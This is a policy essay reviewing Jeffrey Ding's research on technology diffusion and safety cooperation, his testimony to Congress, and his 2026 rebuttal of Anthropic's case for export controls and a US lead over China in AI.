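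The industries also differ in ways unrelated to reputation. China has a handful of nuclear operators, all state-controlled, and a few large airline groups, but a great many chemical companies, some of them small. Chinese regulators can watch a few big companies closely without any foreign association. The best evidence for Ding and Li's mechanism would be safety improvements that followed an association's help while the government's own rules and inspections stayed the same.

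### From nuclear and industrial safety to AI

Ding draws cautious conclusions about AI. In *Machine Failing* he argues that military AI will arrive as software, through the same procurement system, and may repeat its failures. He recommends involving operators early, and is sceptical of the Pentagon's enthusiasm for faster, more flexible development, which officials usually justify on grounds of efficiency rather than safety. Involving operators early is the easiest of his lessons to apply to AI, at least for displays and controls. It helps less with the AI model itself, which learns its behaviour from data and may act unpredictably in situations that neither users nor developers thought to test.

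The nuclear paper has more to do with China. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz presents Ding's as a case for managing competition through cooperation on safety, and notes that it also bears on whether proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI" are feasible. Critics of the analogy object that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies develop much of it, and that people disagree about its risks. They add that AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it is worth knowing when a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

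The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology is awkward for Ding, because his book depends on treating it as one. One common safety method, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, also makes the model more useful, whereas a lock on a warhead doesn't make the warhead more powerful. A US company that shared such a method with a Chinese developer would help it make a product that more businesses would want to adopt, which on Ding's theory would add to China's power. Hatz also cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

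Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of AI safety work for the risk that cooperation would improve AI capabilities, expose secrets or give a partner a chance to do harm. They judge cooperation to be easier on shared protocols and verification than on shared infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what both sides already know, so they resemble the early locks on nuclear weapons (PALs). Verification means checking claims, for example about how much computing power a company used to train a model. It need not improve anyone's AI, but inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware and security, and a partner could build a hidden flaw into the checking system. Evaluating whether a model could help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon may require secret knowledge of the weapons. Nobody has yet tested most of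 these judgements in practice.

For the harder areas, Ding's theory requires scientists who already trust each other. Some of these relationships exist. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. The two governments had much less contact. In 2024 they held a dedicated dialogue on AI in Geneva, and they also agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

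China also has bodies that look a little like the associations in "Reputation Collectives". *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) describes an alliance that the country's leadership set up as part of its industrial strategy. CAICT, the think tank whose safety evaluations ChinAI follows, has released voluntary safety commitments that several leading Chinese developers signed. CAICT usually leaves high-risk models unnamed, which resembles the protection from shaming that Ding and Li describe. The newer China AI Safety and Development Association grew out of efforts by internationally connected Chinese experts to join global discussions of frontier risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

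These are national bodies, mostly close to the state, while Ding and Li's mechanism works through foreign companies that have their own reasons to help. Caixin's *China’s Industry Groups Must Serve the Market* (2026) discusses a reform to cut the remaining ties between Chinese industry associations and government, but the same policy calls for strict supervision of the associations. Four US companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on AI safety.

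Even a truly international association would need members who expected to suffer from each other's accidents. A disaster involving one company's AI might bring stricter regulation for all of them, but customers can often switch to another model quickly, and an American developer could gain business from a Chinese failure. Power companies in different countries rarely compete for customers, so they can help a weaker operator at little commercial cost, while AI developers would be helping a competitor.

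## Advice to Congress and the dispute over an AI race with China

Ding has spent several years telling Congress that it overestimates Chinese AI developers, whom policymakers in Washington mostly discuss as rivals to beat. He testified twice in 2023 and made the same case in two *Foreign Affairs* essays. In May 2026 he used this argument against Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models and wants tighter export controls.

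### The 2023 testimony

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, held a hearing in February 2023 on how China trains its future workforce. Ding pointed out that the commission's 2022 report mentioned "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" twice. He also criticised a report from Harvard's Belfer Center for reading too much into China's large number of computer science graduates. He countered that, by his own count, 29 universities in China could train average AI engineers, compared with 159 in the US.

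Ding's comparison of public budgets depends less on elite research. In 2018 China spent a smaller share of its GDP on education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, but a far larger share on research and development. He cites specialists on Chinese science who suggest this is because education spending takes longer to produce visible technological progress.

He made three recommendations:

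- Keep calm and avoid overhyping China. Ding expected the US lead in science and technology to last, and he warned that even the most agreeable interventions can backfire.
- Revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice from 1972 to 1995.
- Fund diffusion, through community colleges that train people to work with AI and through technology centres and field services that help small businesses adopt it.

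A revived assessment office could also fill a gap in Ding's evidence. He told Johanna Costigan in a ChinaFile interview that figures on adoption are harder to find than figures on research funding, patents and publications.

In September 2023 he repeated the recommendations, adapted to AI, before the Senate Intelligence Committee. His written statement, Ding (2023), *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, also covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT. He and the researcher Jenny Xiao had found 17 Chinese models that used Nvidia chips and only three that used Chinese ones. His early research suggested that small and medium-sized Chinese businesses could not yet run such models cheaply enough. He also urged the senators not to let fear of China stop them from regulating AI.

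### What the senators asked

The Senate Intelligence Committee's transcript, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), records a sharp disagreement about openness. James Lankford of Oklahoma asked how the US should treat research partnerships with Chinese organisations. Ding described a "Fortress America" approach, in which the US tries to stop any technological secret from reaching China, and a "run faster" approach, in which it accepts some leaks because its companies gain from contact with researchers elsewhere. He thought openness would always favour the US in the long run, and gave the example of satellites, on which the US had relaxed export controls after Chinese companies found European suppliers.

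Lankford replied that satellites were already a developed technology, whereas a partner in AI research would get each advance almost as soon as the Americans did. Michael Bennet of Colorado drew the opposite lesson from space. He thought the lack of export controls and weak protection of intellectual property had helped China become a near-equal in space. Ding did not get to answer either of them. Under Ding's theory, early access matters less than Lankford feared, because most of the gain comes later, when ordinary companies adopt the technology. That argument is reasonable for economic growth but weaker for intelligence and weapons, the committee's main concern.

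Other senators were more receptive. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico asked what threatened American diffusion, and Ding answered that the government favoured research spending over training average engineers. Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked whether the fastest diffusion was also the best. Ding said no, because people might turn against an unsafe technology that had spread too quickly. Sensible regulation, he added, could slow adoption at first but increase it in the long run.

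### Two essays in *Foreign Affairs*

The advice on regulation came from a June 2023 essay, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023). The three were responding to executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had warned senators that regulation might let China or another country move faster. They argued that Chinese language models trailed foreign ones by "years, not months". For example, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's WuDao 2.0 had impressed *Forbes* with ten times as many parameters (the internal numbers that determine how a model processes information) as OpenAI's GPT-3, but the count was inflated because WuDao combined predictions from several models. Chinese developers also faced stricter rules than American ones. One Chinese chief executive joked that the country's models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989,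 the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

Huey-Meei Chang, co-author of an earlier study of Chinese AI, challenged the essay in a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website. Chang cited a July 2023 study that found the top Chinese models not far behind Western ones, and argued that China did not need to be at the cutting edge to win.

The gap has since narrowed. By May 2026, the US lead was "at least several months", according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), and in August Kynge described Chinese models as catching up with their US rivals in *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). The essay's estimate is therefore no longer a good reason to regulate without worrying about China. Ding's wider theory is less affected because it does not depend on China staying behind in invention. It even supports Chang's second point, since a country that adopts AI well can gain from models slightly behind the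 best.

The second essay, *The Innovation Fallacy* (Ding 2024), is closer to the theory. Ding criticised the US for denying visas to Chinese graduate students in advanced technical fields and for restricting high-end chips. He argued that no country monopolised the basic inventions of earlier industrial revolutions, so the US could not cut China off from AI. He would rather the US focus on adopting AI at home. This is a good argument against expecting a permanent monopoly, but supporters of the controls could be satisfied with a delay. Advanced chips are also harder to copy than ideas, because very few companies can make them.

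### What policymakers took up

Little in US policy since then resembles Ding's programme. The CHIPS and Science Act authorised money for technical training, but Congress passed it in 2022, before either testimony. In 2024 Ding said on a podcast from ITIF, a Washington think tank, that the Commerce Department cared more about the next round of export controls than about the workforce. His host, Rob Atkinson, recalled that an early version of the act would have greatly expanded the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, whose specialists help smaller manufacturers use new technology. Congress dropped the expansion and kept $49 billion for chip factories.

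The word "diffusion" did catch on in the Trump administration, but with a different meaning. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a strategy of exporting American hardware, software and standards as widely as possible, while Ding is mainly interested in whether companies at home use the technology. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for the US to give China a reason to build its own. Ding objects to the export controls for a similar reason, but Sacks wants the whole world to depend on American technology.

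Beijing has come closer to doing what Ding advises, although nothing suggests that it took the idea from him. According to Transformer, China's "AI+" plan does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), the human-level or better AI that many Americans imagine as the goal of a race.

### Anthropic's case for a lead

Anthropic published *2028* on 14 May 2026. The company expects transformative AI, meaning AI that can change economies and the balance of power on a large scale, to exist by 2028. It considers compute, the chips that developers use to train and run models, the most important input. Talent, data and better methods also matter, but a developer without enough compute can't make much use of them because it can run fewer experiments and so finds fewer improvements. As AI does more of the research itself, developers with more compute should pull further ahead.

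By this reasoning, China should be well behind. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It attributes the small gap between the two countries' models partly to Chinese talent and partly to evasion. Smugglers bring in banned chips, and US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese developers also use American chips in data centres abroad, which the controls don't cover. Anthropic also accuses them of "distillation attacks", in which they open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models and copy the models' abilities.

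Anthropic thinks that if the US and its allies stopped these practices, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the US has that lead, and China reaches the abilities that American developers release that year only in 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing gets more out of them by spreading them faster through the economy and the armed forces.

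Anthropic has several reasons for wanting a large lead. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could remove that limit. A state could also deploy a new military capability, such as finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating drone swarms, "in weeks, not years". In a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper safety measures. A large lead would also give the US more influence over safety in China.

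Anthropic lists adoption as one of four fronts in the AI competition with China, and accepts that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by using them better. It still considers capability most important because it expects better models to drive adoption.

### Ding's reply in ChinAI #360

Ding replied on 26 May with *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (Ding, 2026), which compares the company's policy writing to religious dogma and disputes seven of its assumptions. He first points out that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that the company was now talking about 2028. Ding says he has heard since 2017 that such AI is two years away. But a forecast that slips by a year or two is weak evidence that such AI is another decade away, and AI became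 far more capable in the meantime.

His argument about diffusion is better supported. In his book he found long delays for more than ten general-purpose technologies, and he has also studied how armed forces adopted electricity, which took decades and mattered most in communications, transport and logistics. In the ITIF interview he said that people in the late nineteenth century had expected electric rays that could sweep a battlefield. He also notes that Anthropic's source for "weeks" is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where he thinks people have exaggerated AI's role in drones.

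Ding had cautioned in both of his 2023 testimonies that his argument about growth had less bearing on military power. The electricity study extends the argument to armed forces, but it covers one technology that needed new wiring and machinery, whereas an army can sometimes add AI to equipment it already has. In 2023 Ding told the Senate Intelligence Committee that, as far as he knew, no leading military was using the most advanced AI methods at scale. By 2026, according to Anthropic, China's military was buying systems that used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Buying these systems doesn't mean the whole army can use them well, but it is a quicker start than electricity had.

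Ding accepts that AI might differ from earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development. In response, he cites an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and their main job became designing the conditions in which AI agents worked. He infers that a whole economy would need much longer to adjust. But the experiment also shows that a small team could hand over all its coding once it had changed how it worked. One reader, who credited Ding's book with shaping their view of diffusion, commented that Ding had not taken seriously the prospect of AI improving itself very quickly.

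Ding has a stronger case against Anthropic's more pessimistic scenario, in which China overtakes the US in adoption while using slightly worse models. He reports that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. In a forthcoming paper, he also finds that China lags well behind the US in sharing technology, facilities and staff between its civilian and military sectors. He has used the cloud comparison for some time, and he gave the senators a similar one with data from 2018. Even so, for Anthropic's scenario to happen, China would have to move from behind the US to ahead of it within two years.

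He also rejects the framing of AI's future as a choice between democracy and authoritarianism. Ding shares the concern about surveillance but compares the fear that Chinese AI will entrench dictatorships elsewhere with the earlier hope that the internet would spread democracy. He does not think the two countries' technologies are separate enough for one side to win outright. The American start-up Perplexity, for instance, lets subscribers use a model from China's Moonshot AI.

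Ding qualifies some of his other objections. Anthropic had warned that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own, Beijing would have had first access to it. Ding sees some validity in this because China has rules on reporting vulnerabilities to the government, though it is unclear whom they cover. On safety, he doubts that a large US lead makes AI safer. He welcomes Anthropic's wish to work with China, but thinks tighter chip controls would undermine that cooperation, especially if the chips themselves are used to check what companies do with them. He accepts that the controls might still be worthwhile.

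### Export controls on a longer timeline

The timeline matters so much to Ding because the controls give the US a lead over China now but may later push China to develop advanced chips of its own and rebuild supply chains beyond the reach of future US rules. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the US benefits from its lead before China can make these changes. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, China could have its own advanced chips by the time they matter most.

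Anthropic disputes the claimed drawbacks of the export controls. It points out that China's main chip programmes are older than the controls and have not come close to challenging the US and its allies. But the controls could still have sped up those programmes, since Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's best chips have more reason to buy Chinese ones. Meituan, a Chinese company, has already trained a model, LongCat-2.0, on Chinese chips.

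Ding's argument also has a gap. Companies need chips to run AI as well as to train it, so widespread adoption takes a great deal of compute. If diffusion over decades decides the contest, a lasting chip shortage would slow the adoption in China that he considers most important. The controls would then be more useful than he allows, unless China can make enough chips for running models, which is the part of the market where its new chip companies are most competitive.

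### How fast capability becomes power

It is too early to tell whether Anthropic's date is right, let alone to judge a process that Ding expects to take decades. So far, observers can judge only how fast AI is improving and, separately, how fast people are putting it to use.

The best reason to take a short timeline seriously is that AI is helping to develop AI. Anthropic reports that developers increasingly use AI to help build new models, which could shorten the path to transformative AI. The company has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's experiment with three engineers also supports the claim. This evidence counts against Ding's scepticism about short timelines, but we can't infer from it how soon a hospital or an army could use the results.

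Productivity figures may not settle the matter for years. In 2023 Ding told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the productivity boost from computers had taken more decades to arrive than people first predicted. He would therefore expect small gains from AI in the next few years, but such gains would also be compatible with a sharp rise once AI systems can do whole jobs with little supervision.

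Software security has moved much faster. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, and says Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox that month than in all of 2025. Mozilla already had engineers who could check and fix the bugs the model found, so most of the delays Ding describes didn't apply. For this kind of work, Anthropic's timescale of "weeks" is more accurate than Ding's decades.

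Ding is less alarmed by the same case. He calls Mythos a wake-up call, but points out that many of Mozilla's systems turned out to be relatively well protected, and he is not convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders. These points concern how dangerous the new ability is, but leave open how quickly attackers could use it. An organisation without Mozilla's engineers may take far longer to repair its software, so slow diffusion could itself leave it exposed.
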